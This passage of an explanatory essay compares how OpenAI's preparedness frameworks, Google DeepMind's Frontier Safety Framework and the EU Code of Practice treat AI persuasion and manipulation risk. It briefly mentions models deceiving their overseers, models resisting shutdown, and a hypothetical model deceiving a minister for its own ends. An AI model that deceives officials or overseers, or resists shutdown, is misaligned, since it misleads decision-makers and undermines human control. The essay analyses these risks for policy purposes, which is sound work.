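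The argument is hard to test because even a small effect would matter. If the chance of a major war were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure) and worse public reasoning raised it to 1.1 per cent, the chance of at least one over thirty years would rise from about 26 per cent to about 28 per cent. Many millions of lives could depend on that difference, but nobody could detect it by counting wars.

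### How developers and the EU rank the danger

An early OpenAI framework tracked persuasion as one of the company's most serious risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that dropped persuasion. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company added that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that it supports laws on tracing where AI-made content comes from. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

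OpenAI has five criteria and didn't explain which of them persuasion fails. The answer depends on the kind of persuasion.

| OpenAI's criterion | A covert election campaign | A false warning to a minister |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a path to severe harm | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Measurable: tests can track the danger | Partly, through experiments on opinions | Barely, since the trust builds up over years |
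| Severe: thousands of victims or vast economic damage | Rarely | Yes |
| Net new: not possible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Doubtful, though AI makes it cheaper | Doubtful, since a human spy can also plant a false report |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Yes |

So OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for propaganda than for attempts to deceive people in power. The best argument for it is that persuasion is hard to measure. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) said that persuasion was hard to test before release and a vaguer risk than chemical or biological weapons, and that handling it through OpenAI's terms of service was reasonable. Another expert told Fortune that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming.

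Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion is no longer even a research category. This is a strong objection, because OpenAI created those categories partly for dangers that it can't yet measure rigorously. One category still includes tricking people during a long task such as a cyberattack, and another includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. But OpenAI has no category for whether a model could fool a government.

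Google DeepMind (2025) went in the other direction on 22 September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which it thinks a model could pose a severe risk. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

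In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory. The level remains in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. An analysis of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The framework lists manipulation under misuse, which would fit a foreign state that used a model to deceive the minister. It covers misalignment separately, so a model that deceived her for its own ends might not count under this heading.

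The European Union's Code of Practice sets out what developers of the most capable general-purpose models should do about systemic risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four of these: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios showing how each risk could occur. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader than OpenAI's of severe harm. It includes harm to fundamental rights and democratic processes, so manipulation can qualify even if nobody dies.

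The EU's list has brought persuasion back into OpenAI's official documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and a Californian law, while keeping the first as the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks, but none for manipulation. Like Google, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and it thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code, by contrast, treats model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life.

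OpenAI promised in August 2026 to develop its original framework further, but the announcement was about hacking and alignment and didn't mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

Monitoring after release makes sense for influence campaigns, because they involve many messages and a company can interrupt them halfway through. It is much less suited to the case of the minister's adviser. The company may have no way to read conversations on a government's secret network, and the missiles might already have been launched by the time anyone reviewed the false warning.
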